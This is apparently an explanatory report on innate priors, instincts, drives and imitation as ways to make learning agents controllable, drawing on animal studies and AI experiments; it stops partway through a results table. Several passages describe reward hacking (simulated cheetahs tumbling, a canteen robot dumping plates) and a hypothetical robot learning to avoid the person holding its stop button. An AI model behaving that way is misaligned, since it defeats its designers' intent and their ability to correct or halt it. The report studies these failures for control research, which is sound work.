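# Built-in instincts, innate priors and social learning as ways to make artificial agents controllable

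## What it means for a learning machine to have something innate

A learning agent is a program, or a robot running one, that observes its surroundings, acts on them, and changes how it acts with experience. Learning makes an agent useful in places its designers could not map in advance, but it also makes it harder to guarantee how the agent will behave, because its behaviour depends on what it encounters. Some researchers propose to reduce that uncertainty by building in some knowledge, a fixed reflex, or a source of wants before the agent learns anything. Others propose that the agent learn its behaviour from people or other machines. Both ideas borrow from animals, which are born with many instincts and learn much of the rest of their behaviour from those around them.

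A robot that clears tables in a canteen follows a *policy*, a rule that maps what it observes (camera images, the position of its arm) to what it does (motor commands). The policy is usually a neural network. A *reward* is a number that scores the result, perhaps one point for each plate that reaches the dishwasher and minus five for each breakage. In *reinforcement learning*, the robot learns by trial and error to obtain more reward. It tries movements, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make movements that led to points more likely. The robot's *lifetime learning* is everything that individual robot learns after its starting state is in place, as opposed to the design (or, in an animal, the evolution) that came before.

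"Innate" means present before lifetime learning begins, and it covers things that work quite differently. An *innate prior* is an assumption about the world or about good behaviour that an agent has before it learns, and that evidence can revise. For example, designers could start a robot off with the assumption that glasses near a table's edge tend to fall. An *instinct* is a built-in response that the agent's own learning does not change. The designers could wire the robot's arm to freeze whenever it touches skin, and keep that wiring out of reach of the training procedure. An *innate drive* is a built-in source of reward or penalty that shapes what the agent learns to want without dictating its actions. The designers could penalise the robot slightly for every decibel of clatter and let it find its own way of being quiet.

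### Why a blank learner cannot learn

Any learner has to generalize beyond the data it has seen, and the data alone never determine how. A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it generalize in one way rather than another. The proof that every learner needs one is called "no free lunch". *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with an example about breakfast.

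Someone gets a bowl of oatmeal on each of three mornings and, before tasting it, guesses whether it will be tasty, going only by the earlier bowls. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible guessing rules, including sensible ones (expect the same as yesterday), perverse ones (expect the opposite) and one that always predicts "tasty". Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. This is because whatever a rule predicts on a given morning, the prediction is wrong in half of the histories still possible. Averaged over all eight histories, every rule is wrong half the time, the same as guessing by coin flip.

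David Wolpert, who derived general theorems of this kind in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept the arithmetic but not the conclusion. The average treats every history as equally likely, which would mean that the past carries no information about the future, so no method can do better than another. Without that assumption, a weaker claim still holds, that any procedure that works from data alone will do badly in some situation where another procedure does well. When a learner succeeds in a particular situation, it is because its bias suits that situation.

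Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that a learner does not need separate hand-made innate knowledge for each job. Almost any dataset drawn at random is incompressible, meaning that no program much shorter than the data can reproduce it, but real datasets from very different subjects compress well. The team reshaped tables of advertising clicks and airline delays into images, trained networks designed for vision on them, and still derived guarantees that the networks would generalise. Even language models with random, untrained weights gave higher probability to simple number sequences. One flexible learner with a preference for simple solutions can therefore handle many kinds of problem. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) holds that every computable learning method, including deep networks, has restrictive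 biases. The two claims are compatible because a preference for simplicity is itself a bias, though a very general one.

The no free lunch theorems are a weak argument for building instincts or safety knowledge into a machine. They show that a learner needs something innate, but that could be as little as a preference for simple patterns. Such a preference may be enough to make a learner capable without making it well behaved, because simplicity does not determine which behaviour people would accept.

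Biases also differ in how strict they are. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) distinguishes restriction biases, which rule out some solutions, from soft inductive biases, which allow every solution but favor some over others. An innate prior in the sense used here is a soft bias. An instinct is closer to a restriction bias, but it restricts the agent's actions rather than its beliefs.

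### Reflexes, predispositions and drives in animals

Rodents avoid the smell of carnivores, and Ferrero, Lemon and colleagues (2011), in *Detection and avoidance of a carnivore odor by prey*, traced much of that avoidance to one chemical, 2-phenylethylamine. They found raised levels of it in the urine of 18 of the 19 carnivore species they sampled and in none of the 19 other mammals. They then placed odours in one corner of a square arena and tracked 12 rats for ten minutes at a time. With plain water in the corner, the rats spent 26.7% of their time in that quadrant, about the quarter expected if they had no preference. This fell to 5.2% with lion urine and 8.0% with the chemical alone, but a closely related molecule had no such effect (29%). When they used an enzyme to remove the chemical from diluted lion urine, the rats no longer significantly avoided the urine, and when they put the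 chemical back, the avoidance returned.

Nothing in a laboratory rat's life teaches it about lions, so its avoidance of this carnivore chemical is about as close to an instinct as animal behaviour comes, though it is not a perfect example. *Wild Norway Rats Do Not Avoid Predator Scents When Collecting Food* (2018) reports its title finding for rats in a familiar habitat. In *Fear effects on bank voles* (2022), the same carnivore chemical was the strongest repellent tested, but a fox compound that had repelled Ferrero's mice attracted the voles. Animal reflexes vary with context and species, and the definition's instinct, which learning cannot change, is an engineer's idealisation of them.

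A newly hatched chick attaches itself to its mother by *imprinting*, a fast kind of learning in which a young bird forms a bond with a conspicuous object it sees early in life. But chicks prefer some objects to others even before they imprint. Rosa-Salva, Mayer and Vallortigara (2019), in *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks*, hatched chicks in darkness and kept them there for about two days. They then put each chick in a running wheel between an intact stuffed hen and another that they had cut into small pieces and stuck in random order onto a box. Ten of 12 chicks ran further towards the intact hen, one ran further towards the scrambled one, and one ran equally far both ways. The sample is small, though the result replicates earlier work. Versace, Schill and colleagues (2016), in *Naïve Chicks Prefer Hollow Objects*, expected chicks to favour solid cylinders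 but found that they favoured hollow ones. Imprinting on a filled cylinder weakened this preference.

The best evidence that experience revises such a bias comes from colour. In *Spontaneous biases enhance generalization in the neonate brain*, Wang, Vasas and colleagues (2024) gave 59 inexperienced chicks a choice between a red and a yellow disc. The chicks scored 0.649 in favour of red, where 0.5 would mean indifference. After one day of exposure to red, chicks clearly preferred it to the more distant colours, while one day of exposure to yellow left them with hardly any preference. After five days, though, the chicks that had lived with yellow strongly preferred it, so the bias had slowed the learning of yellow without preventing it. Wang and colleagues model this as a Bayesian process in which the chick initially values red about twice as highly as yellow and each exposure raises the value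 of the colour it sees. They suggest that chicks favour red because a red thing is more likely to be a hen. A hen is mostly brown, but so is much of the landscape, whereas red is rare in the background and appears on the hen's head.

Imprinting and the predisposition that precedes it seem to be partly separate machinery. According to *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (2019), damage to one region of the chick's forebrain eliminates learned preferences for artificial objects such as coloured boxes, but only partly removes the preference when the object is a stuffed fowl. (Some AI researchers take imprinting as a model for attaching a drive to a concept that a machine has yet to learn.)

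Hunger makes eating rewarding but gives a rat no built-in route to food, so the rat learns whatever works where it lives, whether that means pressing a lever in a laboratory or raiding bins behind a restaurant. Pain works the same way, except that it punishes rather than rewards. Jerking a paw off a hot surface is a reflex, but the unpleasantness that keeps the animal away from that surface the next day is a drive. The drive doesn't specify how the animal stays away, so two animals with identical drives can develop quite different habits.

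### How far evidence can move a prior

A small calculation shows the difference between a prior and an instinct. Two learners estimate how often an action, such as carrying glasses stacked five high, is safe. Each starts with a *Beta distribution*, a standard way of spreading belief over an unknown rate between 0 and 1. Its two parameters act like counts of safe and unsafe attempts already seen. Beta(9,1) stands for nine safe attempts and one unsafe one, and Beta(1,1) stands for one of each, which spreads belief evenly over all rates. A learner that starts from Beta(*a*, *b*) and then sees *s* safe outcomes in *n* attempts estimates the rate as (*a* + *s*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

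| Evidence so far | From Beta(9,1) | From Beta(1,1) | From Beta(900,100) | Fixed at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 safe in 10 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 200 safe in 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

After ten attempts, the optimistic learner estimates the chance of a safe outcome at 11/20, and the even-handed one at 3/12. If the robot acts whenever its estimate is above one half, the optimistic learner will keep stacking glasses after eight breakages, while the even-handed one will have stopped. With 3 safe outcomes in 15 attempts, the optimistic learner's estimate is 12/25, or 0.48, and it stops too. After a thousand attempts, the starting points hardly affect the estimates.

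The last column represents a robot with a reflex, whose wiring treats stacking as 90% safe no matter how many glasses break. A reflex against stacking would be just as fixed, even if stacking were harmless, and it would also prevent the robot from collecting evidence about stacking, because the robot would never stack glasses.

The learner in the Beta(900,100) column starts with the same estimate as the first, 0.90, but its prior is worth a thousand imagined outcomes instead of ten, so a thousand real outcomes lower the estimate only to 0.55. Evidence can revise a prior this strong, but only in the long run. If an agent makes only a few dozen attempts in its life, a strong enough prior is in practice an instinct, because the agent won't gather enough evidence to change it much.

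Beta(1,1) is also a prior, and it assumes that the world is fairly steady. In the oatmeal example, it gives three tasty bowls in a row a probability of 1/4, but two tasty bowls followed by a bad one only 1/12. A learner that gave all eight possible three-bowl histories the same probability would always estimate a 0.5 chance that the next bowl is tasty, whatever it had eaten.

### Four things that "controllable" can mean

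In this report, *controllable behaviour* means behaviour that designers can predict, keep within limits, correct, and direct at what they intend. Behaviour can easily have one of these properties without the others, but people often treat an argument that establishes one as if it established all four.

Innate behaviour can be predictable without being limited or open to correction. In *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* (2005), chicks with no visual experience approached moving points of light that traced an animal's gait, even when the animal was a cat. An experimenter can predict this behaviour with some confidence. But it leads the chick towards a potential predator, nothing in the bias would stop the chick at a safe distance from a real one, and an observer has no way to stop the behaviour.

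A governor can cap the canteen robot's speed at walking pace, but it doesn't determine where the robot goes, what goal it pursues, or whether retraining would change either.

The robot could be correctable without having the other properties. This would be true on its first day, when its network has random weights, if its stop button worked and its supervisor's retraining always succeeded. The supervisor could correct anything the robot did, but only afterwards. Nobody could predict its next movement, nothing would limit the damage it did before someone reached the button, and it would have no goal yet.

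A robot could also have exactly the goal its designers intended, clearing tables, and still be uncontrollable in every other respect. It might clear them in unforeseen ways and at unauthorised speeds, and it might learn to avoid the person with the stop button because it can't clear tables once it has been stopped.

On this view, a prior mainly improves an agent's predictions, and mostly early on, before the data outweigh it. Because evidence can override a prior, it is correctable but a poor limit on behavior. An instinct can be a good limit because the agent cannot unlearn it, but this also means that only the designers can correct a badly chosen one. Proposals such as instinct networks, which pair a fixed safety reflex with a learning policy, involve this trade-off. A drive influences what the agent pursues, but it directs the agent only as well as the reward captures what the designers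 meant.

### Taking behaviour from others

Another proposal is to have machines learn good behaviour from agents that already show it. *Imitation learning* is training a policy to reproduce the actions of a *demonstrator*, the human or artificial agent whose behaviour it copies. A canteen worker might steer the robot's arm through five hundred table clearings, and training would then fit the network to produce the same movements from the same camera images. *Social learning* is a broader term for learning from the behaviour of other agents in the same environment, whether or not they mean to teach. For example, a new robot might find out where the dishwasher is by following an older one. Both methods spare the designers from having to write down what good behaviour consists of, but require them to find an agent that already behaves well.

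Baldi and Segerie compare the safeguards on human and machine intelligence, and they put innate and learned safeguards in separate layers. The innate layer is genetic and includes empathy and an aversion to harming others. The learned layer consists of parents and role models, and its machine counterpart is training on human examples and on human ratings of a model's answers. Developers already train models this way, but Baldi and Segerie consider designing an architecture with a built-in sense of empathy and morality an open problem. They also point out that developers control an AI's training data much more finely than anyone controls a child's experiences. They argue by analogy, without experiments, and concede that neither nature nor upbringing has made human intelligence safe.

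An agent that learns by copying still needs something innate. Five hundred demonstrations leave most possible tables unseen. If none of them included a lit candle, what the robot does at a table with one depends on its inductive bias. A social learner also needs a way to choose whom to learn from. In chicks, an innate predisposition may guide this choice. Rosa-Salva and colleagues suggest that it draws the hatchling towards something hen-like, so that it imprints on a plausible parent.

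## Building in knowledge of the world

Chicks hatch with a preference for hen-like objects, a small piece of knowledge about the world that they don't have to learn. Some researchers want machines to start with far more, such as the knowledge that hidden objects still exist or that people act for reasons. They expect such machines to need fewer examples, and they hope people will be able to anticipate the mistakes the machines still make.

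Designers can build knowledge of the world into a neural network's layout, into the range of explanations a learner considers, or into the starting values of the network's *weights*, the connection strengths that training adjusts.

### Convolution

*Convolution* is the standard example of building knowledge into a network's layout. In an ordinary layer, each unit has a separate weight for each pixel, so a layer of 800 units looking at an image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 × 800 = 627,200 weights. If training teaches such a layer to spot the rim of a plate in the top left corner, the layer has learned nothing about rims in the bottom right. A convolutional layer instead has small filters, say three pixels by three, and applies each filter's nine weights at every position, so whatever it learns about rims in one corner also holds in the others. The designers have assumed that a pattern means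 the same thing wherever it appears, which is nearly true of photographs.

The assumption can also be slightly wrong. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a group of stones near the edge of a Go board behaves slightly differently from the same group in the middle. Training cannot correct this within the layer, because it changes the values of the nine weights but keeps them the same at every position. Convolution is therefore as permanent as an instinct, but it does not produce a response. It makes some things easy to learn, and the rest of the network still has to learn how to respond to a plate.

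### Core knowledge

Psychologists who study infants use *core knowledge* to mean the grasp of a few basic domains that children seem to have very early in life. Elizabeth Spelke, who did much of this research, listed six systems in an email that Marcus quotes: objects and their motions, agents and their intentions, social beings and their engagement with each other, approximate number, the geometry of places, and the geometry of shapes. Spelke doubts that there are many more, because an infant with dozens of systems would first have to work out which one applied. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) lists seven, including social groups and other people's mental states.

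Da Costa and colleagues want to give artificial agents this knowledge as a prior over models of the world. Their agent considers many possible accounts of what exists and what causes what, and core knowledge makes some of these accounts more probable before any data come in. They judge the agent's model by its log evidence:

log P(*d*) = E[log P(*d* | *η*)] − KL[P(*η* | *d*) ‖ P(*η*)]

Here *d* is the data and *η* is a candidate account of the world. The first term measures how well the agent's beliefs fit the data after learning. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far learning moved those beliefs from the prior. Suppose a robot starts with 1,024 equally likely explanations for why plates keep sliding off one table, and the data single out one of them. Its beliefs have moved by log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. If core knowledge had ruled out all but 16 explanations in advance,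 they would have moved by only 4 bits, and the robot would have needed less data. But the robot could not learn the correct explanation from any amount of data if core knowledge had ruled it out.

Among other rules, Da Costa and colleagues suggest that objects cannot interact at a distance but agents can. They conclude that when two things seem to interact at a distance, at least one of them is certainly an agent. That conclusion is false in a canteen with an automatic door or a magnetic knife rack. A robot that held the rule with certainty could never learn otherwise, so a rule like this is safer as a strong expectation.

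Some of the experiments that Da Costa and colleagues review did use softer rules. In *theory-based reinforcement learning*, an agent holds beliefs about which small computer program might be generating its game, and chooses actions that promise either reward or information. On a set of simplified Atari games, such an agent learned about as efficiently as people did. In follow-up work, researchers added core knowledge as soft constraints on the programs, and the agents' course of learning became more like that of people. Another system, AXIOM, models its world as a collection of objects and mastered arcade games within 10,000 steps of play. These are good results, but arcade games consist of a few distinct objects that follow fixed rules, and knowledge of objects should help most in that kind of world. Da Costa and colleagues hypothesize that core knowledge will be essential in more complex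 worlds.

### Squeezing a brain through a genome

In animals, whatever is innate has to pass through the genome. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that the genome is much too small to list the brain's connections. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), co-written by Zador, gives the arithmetic. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table with one entry for every possible connection has 302², or about 91,000, entries. Its genome has about 100 million base pairs, each worth two bits, and could hold that table many times over. The human cortex has about ten billion neurons, and its wiring diagram would take at least 10¹⁵ bits. The human genome holds on the order of 10⁹ bits, which is too small by a factor of between a hundred thousand and a million.

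Zador called this mismatch the *genomic bottleneck*. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) states that, as a consequence, brain development must follow orderly rules rather than a look-up table. Short rules can describe large structures. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size. But a grid doesn't produce a specific behaviour, such as a rat avoiding a fox, and it was unclear whether short rules could also produce a network that does.

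The argument sets an upper limit on what an animal can know at birth but doesn't show how much it does know. It also doesn't apply to machines, since a developer can copy every weight of a trained robot into the next one. Shuvaev and colleagues impose the limit anyway, because they suspect that a small genome would keep what is generally useful and lose the incidental details of one training run.

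In their algorithm, every unit of a large network has a binary label, ten digits long in the simplest case. A second, much smaller network takes the labels of two units and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of units that can connect produces the whole large network, so the small network plays the part of a genome. The team trained the large network briefly on a task, trained the genome network to reproduce the resulting weights as well as it could, and then used this imperfect copy as the large network's next starting point. For handwritten digits they went through this cycle 500 times. They were looking for a genome *G* that minimises

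*J* = *E*₀(*G*) + *γH*(*G*)

where *E*₀ is the large network's error before it has had any training of its own, *H* is the information in the genome (they use its number of parameters), and *γ* sets the price of size. In practice they fixed the size and minimised the error.

| Task | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of an ordinary network after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
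| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A network with random weights gets about 10% on both tasks. The smallest genome for the digits had 613 parameters and produced a network with 636,010. When the team shuffled the weights that a genome had generated, accuracy fell to 10%, so the knowledge was in the arrangement of the connections. On the video game BeamRider, a network with 3.3 million weights kept nearly all of its skill when compressed up to about 3,500-fold. The network that scored 94% before training had never trained on digits itself, but it came from many generations of networks that had.

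The team was surprised that the inheritance didn't help the networks learn faster. On the photographs, a compressed network started higher and then followed the same curve as a blank one. Whether the inheritance helped with a new task depended on what the network inherited. Networks that inherited the ability to read digits learned to sort pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than blank networks did, as if they first had to unlearn the digits. Networks that inherited the ability to classify photographs learned to read house numbers just as fast as networks that had received a full copy of the trained weights, although the genome was 92 times smaller. When they inherited only the first layer, they reached 50% accuracy after about 3.2 passes through the data, against 4.8 with a direct copy of that layer. When they inherited only the last two layers, they learned more slowly than a blank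 network. The early layers seem to hold general visual features, while the last layers seem to hold knowledge of particular categories that interferes with learning new categories.

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, describe a later variant in which the genome encodes the probabilities that different types of cell connect, so each network it produces is different. They report that this variant works better than the original at high compression. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* treats the variety as an advantage for the population, but it's a drawback for a designer who wants to predict what one robot will do, because the genome no longer determines exactly which network that robot starts with.

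### Inheriting two layers

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Genes in Intelligent Agents*, tried a cruder kind of inheritance, in which a newborn agent receives a few layers of an ancestor's network unchanged, called "learngenes", and random weights everywhere else. The agents were simulated four-legged robots that had to cross a 120-metre arena, more than half of it covered with obstacles. Each generation had 50 agents, and each agent faced one kind of obstacle (steps, bumps, hills or rubble) and learned by reinforcement over a lifetime of 50 attempts. The researchers then drew agents in groups of three, picked the one with the highest average reward in each group, and put layers from the winners' networks into a pool from which the next generation inherited.

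The experiment ran for 100 generations without fixing in advance which layers would be inherited. Each agent had an "actor" network that controlled its movements and a "critic" network that estimated how well it was doing. Inheriting parts of the critic barely helped. The only pair of actor layers that survived to the end was the network's last two layers.

Newborns with these two layers headed fairly straight for the finishing line before they had learned anything, while blank newborns, which had random weights, thrashed about. Their *control cost*, a penalty for large movements, was 7% of the blank newborns'. They also reached the same reward at least 100 attempts sooner than blank agents on the four familiar obstacles, and did better on four obstacles that no ancestor had met. On dunes, one of the new obstacles, they earned more reward at birth than blank agents did at any point in training.

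Feng and colleagues call this behaviour instinct, but in this report's terms it is an innate prior, because reinforcement learning keeps adjusting the inherited layers throughout the agent's life. The small movements are also less reassuring than they look. The reward was forward speed minus a penalty for large actions, so the ancestors had learned to move gently. Without that penalty, the newborns might have rushed forward.

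The team also compared learngenes with ordinary pre-training, in which an agent trained on all four obstacles passes on its whole network (a later section covers pre-training as a source of priors). The pre-trained agents started well, but on two of the new obstacles they ended up doing worse than agents that had started from nothing. The comparison was uneven, because the learngenes came from 250,000 attempts by ancestors (50 × 50 × 100), while each pre-trained agent had practised for some multiple of a 50-attempt lifetime. But more practice may not have closed the gap, because agents with longer pre-training sometimes did worse on the new obstacles than agents with less. Like the genomic bottleneck, the experiment suggests that an agent can inherit too much.

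### Marcus, Sutton and AlphaZero

Marcus thinks AI researchers have been far too reluctant to build innate machinery into their systems. He describes cognition as a function of innate algorithms, innate ways of representing things, innate knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost no innate algorithms and no innate representations or knowledge. He listed ten candidates for innate machinery, including representations of objects, sets and places, causality, a capacity to weigh costs against benefits, and translation invariance. In a 2017 debate, the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun said that none of the ten had to be innate, though his own best-known work is on convolution, which builds in translation invariance.

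Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, takes the opposite view in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He sees the same pattern throughout 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a subject into a program, the program improves, and then progress stalls until a general method that uses much more computing power overtakes it. His examples come from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He concludes that designers should build in only methods for discovering things, chiefly search and learning, and not what people have already discovered. His examples of what to leave out are space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries, which overlap heavily with Spelke's list. Convolution is an awkward case for him too, because it builds in a symmetry and he acknowledges that modern vision networks keep it.

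Both men use Go as evidence. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman play by playing against itself, and its successor AlphaZero did the same for Go, chess and shogi. DeepMind described the learning as starting *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Marcus lists what the programmers had in fact supplied:

- the rules of the game and the layout of the board;
- convolutional layers;
- a tree search, which explores possible moves and replies and keeps statistics on how they turn out;
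- in AlphaGo Zero, a procedure that exploits the fact that a Go position keeps its meaning under rotation and reflection, which the chess version left out because chess positions do not.

DeepMind's earlier Atari program had no built-in rules or tree search. Marcus infers that it would have failed at Go, and that rules and tree search explain part of AlphaZero's success. This is plausible, but he cites no experiment that tested it, and he admits that his positive case for innateness is weaker than his case against the blank-slate description.

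He is right that AlphaZero was not a blank slate, but tree search, the most important item on his list, is also Sutton's leading example of a general method. Search doesn't include any knowledge of which Go positions are good. AlphaZero did without the human knowledge of strategy that earlier programs had relied on, which is the kind of knowledge Sutton expected to become useless. DeepMind's later MuZero kept the search but learned its own model of each game instead of using supplied rules. These results therefore support building in a way to plan, but give little support to building in facts about the subject.

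### The ARC-AGI tests

A better test of the dispute would require little beyond core knowledge. François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, with this in mind. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules involve concepts such as objects, counting and simple geometry. In 2024 Mineault and colleagues could still cite ARC as a test on which language models did worse than people, and they took such gaps as signs of where the models lacked human inductive biases.

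That gap has largely closed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, tried OpenAI's o3 model in December 2024. The model scored 75.7% within the foundation's limit on computing cost and 87.5% with far more computing. Later models have scored higher.

These scores are strong evidence against the claim that a machine needs hand-written core knowledge to solve such problems, and on this point Sutton's forecast has been more accurate than Marcus's. OpenAI presented o3 as a general reasoning model, and nothing public suggests that it contains a hand-written module for objects or counting.

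These results are not evidence that a machine can do without priors. The model had learned from enormous amounts of human-made material before it saw any test puzzle, and OpenAI had also trained it on many of the public practice puzzles. It could therefore have already learned a working grasp of objects and number from data. A child learns this from far less experience, so built-in knowledge might still save a great deal of learning, as it seems to in the Atari experiments.

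The scores also don't show whether a model solves the puzzles the way a human would, which matters more for control than for capability. Researchers can read a prior that a designer wrote down, but they have to infer a learned one from the model's behavior, and two models with equal scores may have learned different priors.

Sutton's argument is about performance, so a designer could accept it and still choose a less capable machine that behaves predictably. But the history of chess programs suggests that the loss of capability could be large, and that developers who refuse to accept that loss would have the stronger machines.

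### From knowledge to conduct

Mineault and colleagues argue that built-in knowledge would make agents safer. In their view, human-like inductive biases would help an agent interpret limited data reasonably, guide its exploration, and give it defaults when it is uncertain. They point out that people's innate sense of how objects behave helps them explore without getting hurt, and that basic social biases help them learn how to behave from very few examples.

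The claim about exploration has the most behind it. Marcus gives the example of a baby ibex on a cliff, which can't afford to learn about falling by trial and error. Shuvaev and colleagues put the same thought into a formula for survival, in which *p*(*t*) is the chance that an animal is still alive at time *t*, *c*(*t*) is how often it acts correctly, and *α* is how dangerous mistakes are:

*p*(*t* + 1) = *p*(*t*)[1 − *α*(1 − *c*(*t*))]

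With *α* at 0.1 and no learning, an animal that is right 10% of the time has a 39% chance of surviving ten steps, and one that is right 94% of the time has a 94% chance. A robot that starts out competent will likewise do less damage in its first week. The compressed networks and the four-legged robots both show that designers can make a machine competent from the start, but in both experiments the ancestors had already learned much the same job as their descendants. Neither experiment measured accidents, and the simulated robots had nothing around them that they could break.

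The best evidence on interpretation is still that agents with core knowledge learned Atari games efficiently and in a more human-like way. Efficiency has no direct bearing on control. An agent that learns from a tenth of the data has less time to do harm while it learns, but its supervisors also have less time to notice what it is learning. Human-like learning is more relevant to control because people are practised at predicting other people, though two players can improve at the same rate and make different moves. A proper test would measure whether observers are better at forecasting what an agent will do in situations it hasn't met when the agent has human-like priors, which none of the work described here did.

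Defaults are even harder, because a default is partly a decision about what to do. A canteen robot may recognise that it has never seen a lit candle before, but it can't decide from knowledge of objects alone whether to stop, call someone or carry on around the flame. That decision also depends on how bad a fire would be compared with a dirty table.

Mineault and colleagues also argue that a formal description of an agent's biases would let researchers predict and prevent bad behaviour, which would be a real gain in control. But they concede that nobody has managed to write such descriptions outside small prototypes. They propose to give machines these biases by training them on records of human behaviour across many tasks. That may well work, but the biases would then be in the weights of a trained network, and researchers would have no formal description from which to predict bad behaviour.

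Mineault and colleagues also hope to rid machines of what they call alien errors, mistakes that no person or animal would make. An image classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass, for example, may label a cow on sand as a camel. They expect a genomic bottleneck to filter out such errors, because quirks of one training run are unlikely to survive compression. But this error might survive, because "sand means camel" is a short rule and, as they acknowledge, backgrounds are fairly reliable clues in photographs. Their fuller remedy is to train machines in the order in which evolution proceeded, starting with tasks such as tracking a moving animal against a changing background, so that the machines learn to discount backgrounds before they learn to label pictures. In support, they calculate that finding the one correct combination of 20 yes-or-no choices takes up to 2²⁰, or about a million,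 tries, but at most 5 × 2⁴ = 80 with four known waypoints. The saving depends on someone supplying the waypoints, and the calculation doesn't show whether the final machine would make human-like mistakes.

Shuvaev and colleagues observed how a simulated cheetah moved when trained to run forward as fast as it could. Ordinary training often produced cheetahs that tumbled on their heads or slid on their backs, which earned about as much reward as running. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, getting the reward in a way the designers didn't intend. Cheetahs that started from a genome compressed by a factor of 4.9 ran conventionally from the first attempt, and the team saw no tumbling or sliding. When the team raised gravity by half, these cheetahs did badly at first, but recovered much faster than cheetahs that had inherited a full set of trained weights, many of which first had to unlearn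 tumbling or sliding.

This is the best evidence in this area that an innate prior can make behaviour more like what designers intend, but it comes from a single simulated task, and the learning curves are based on four training runs. The likely explanation is that running has a simpler description than the tricks, so the small genome had room for running but not for the tricks. When a trick is simpler than the intended behaviour, compression should favour the trick. For example, a canteen robot that earns points for empty tables could tip everything onto the floor, which takes much less skill than carrying plates.

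Even perfect knowledge of the world would not determine an agent's aims. An agent that plans picks the action with the highest expected value, Σ P(*outcome* | *action*) × U(*outcome*). Built-in knowledge improves the probabilities, P, but does not affect U, the value of each outcome. Suppose two canteen robots both know that a stack of five plates falls 30% of the time and that a single plate never does. The first gets one point for each plate delivered and loses five for each plate broken. It values a stack at 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 25 = −4 and a single plate at 1, so it carries plates one at a time. The second gets the same points but no penalty, so it values the stack at 3.5 and carries all five at once. A third robot that gained points for breakages would use the same knowledge to break plates. Core knowledge of agents can also serve bad aims. A robot that understands people's intentions is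 better at helping them, but also better at avoiding someone who is about to press its stop button. Designers who want to change what a robot pursues have to change the values, for example with an innate drive.

Da Costa and colleagues work in a framework called *active inference*, which puts an agent's knowledge and preferences in one model but keeps them mathematically separate. The framework has no separate reward. The agent's model of the world includes how the world ought to be from the agent's point of view, and the agent acts to make its observations fit the model. One of the quantities it minimises is the divergence between what it predicts will happen and what it prefers, and designers can change the preferences without changing its knowledge of objects. Da Costa and colleagues propose that the agent should infer people's preferences and then act to fulfil them. Core knowledge of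 other minds would help with the inference, but designers would have to build in the requirement to act on it separately.

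## Fixed safety reflexes beside a learning policy

Being able to predict that plates break doesn't make a robot careful with them, so some researchers build in care as a reflex. They are most concerned with the learning period, when programmers usually make the robot explore by adding random noise to its actions. In a simulator a bad attempt does no harm, but a canteen robot that swings its arm at random may hit someone. To prevent this, they propose running a second component beside the learning policy, which watches for danger and changes unsafe actions before the motors carry them out.

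### An evolved instinct

Grbic and Risi (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, cite the rat's avoidance of carnivore urine as an example of what they want a machine to have. They give an agent two neural networks. A policy network learns during the agent's lifetime, while an instinct network keeps the weights that evolution gave it. Both receive the same observations, and together they produce each movement:

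1. The policy network proposes an action, with some random noise for exploration.
2. The instinct network proposes an action of its own, along with a number *s* between 0 and 1 for each direction of movement.
3. The agent executes *s* × policy action + (1 − *s*) × instinct action.

Suppose the policy outputs a move of 0.08 to the right, towards a hazard. The instinct outputs −0.05, a move to the left, and sets *s* to 0.2. The agent moves 0.2 × 0.08 + 0.8 × (−0.05) = −0.024, slightly away from the hazard. If the instinct had set *s* to 0.9, the agent would have moved 0.067 towards the hazard, close to the policy's original 0.08.

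The simulated evolution uses 480 agents per generation. Each agent inherits starting weights and a noise level for its policy, weights for its instinct, and a learning rate. It then faces four tasks. In each task, the agent explores, updates its policy by reinforcement learning, and makes a final run without noise. Its fitness is the reward from that run minus the penalties it collected while exploring, so evolution favours agents that stay safe while they learn. The best 10% become parents of the next generation, which inherits copies of the parents' starting values with small random changes, but nothing the parents' policies learned.

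The tasks take place on a flat map with four hazard zones. The agent is a point that starts in the centre and must reach one of four goals placed diagonally outwards. It can sense its position and its distance from the hazards, but not the goal, so it has to find the goal through reward. At every step it loses points equal to its distance from the goal, and another 10 if it is inside a hazard zone. An attempt lasts at most 20 steps. Grbic and Risi tested how agents performed with one round of exploration and one policy update, and averaged the results over 20 repetitions.

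| Agent | Average violations | Distance score (nearer 0 is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved policy with evolved instinct | 0.05 | −3.9 |
| Evolved policy that never had an instinct | 0.03 | −11.3 |
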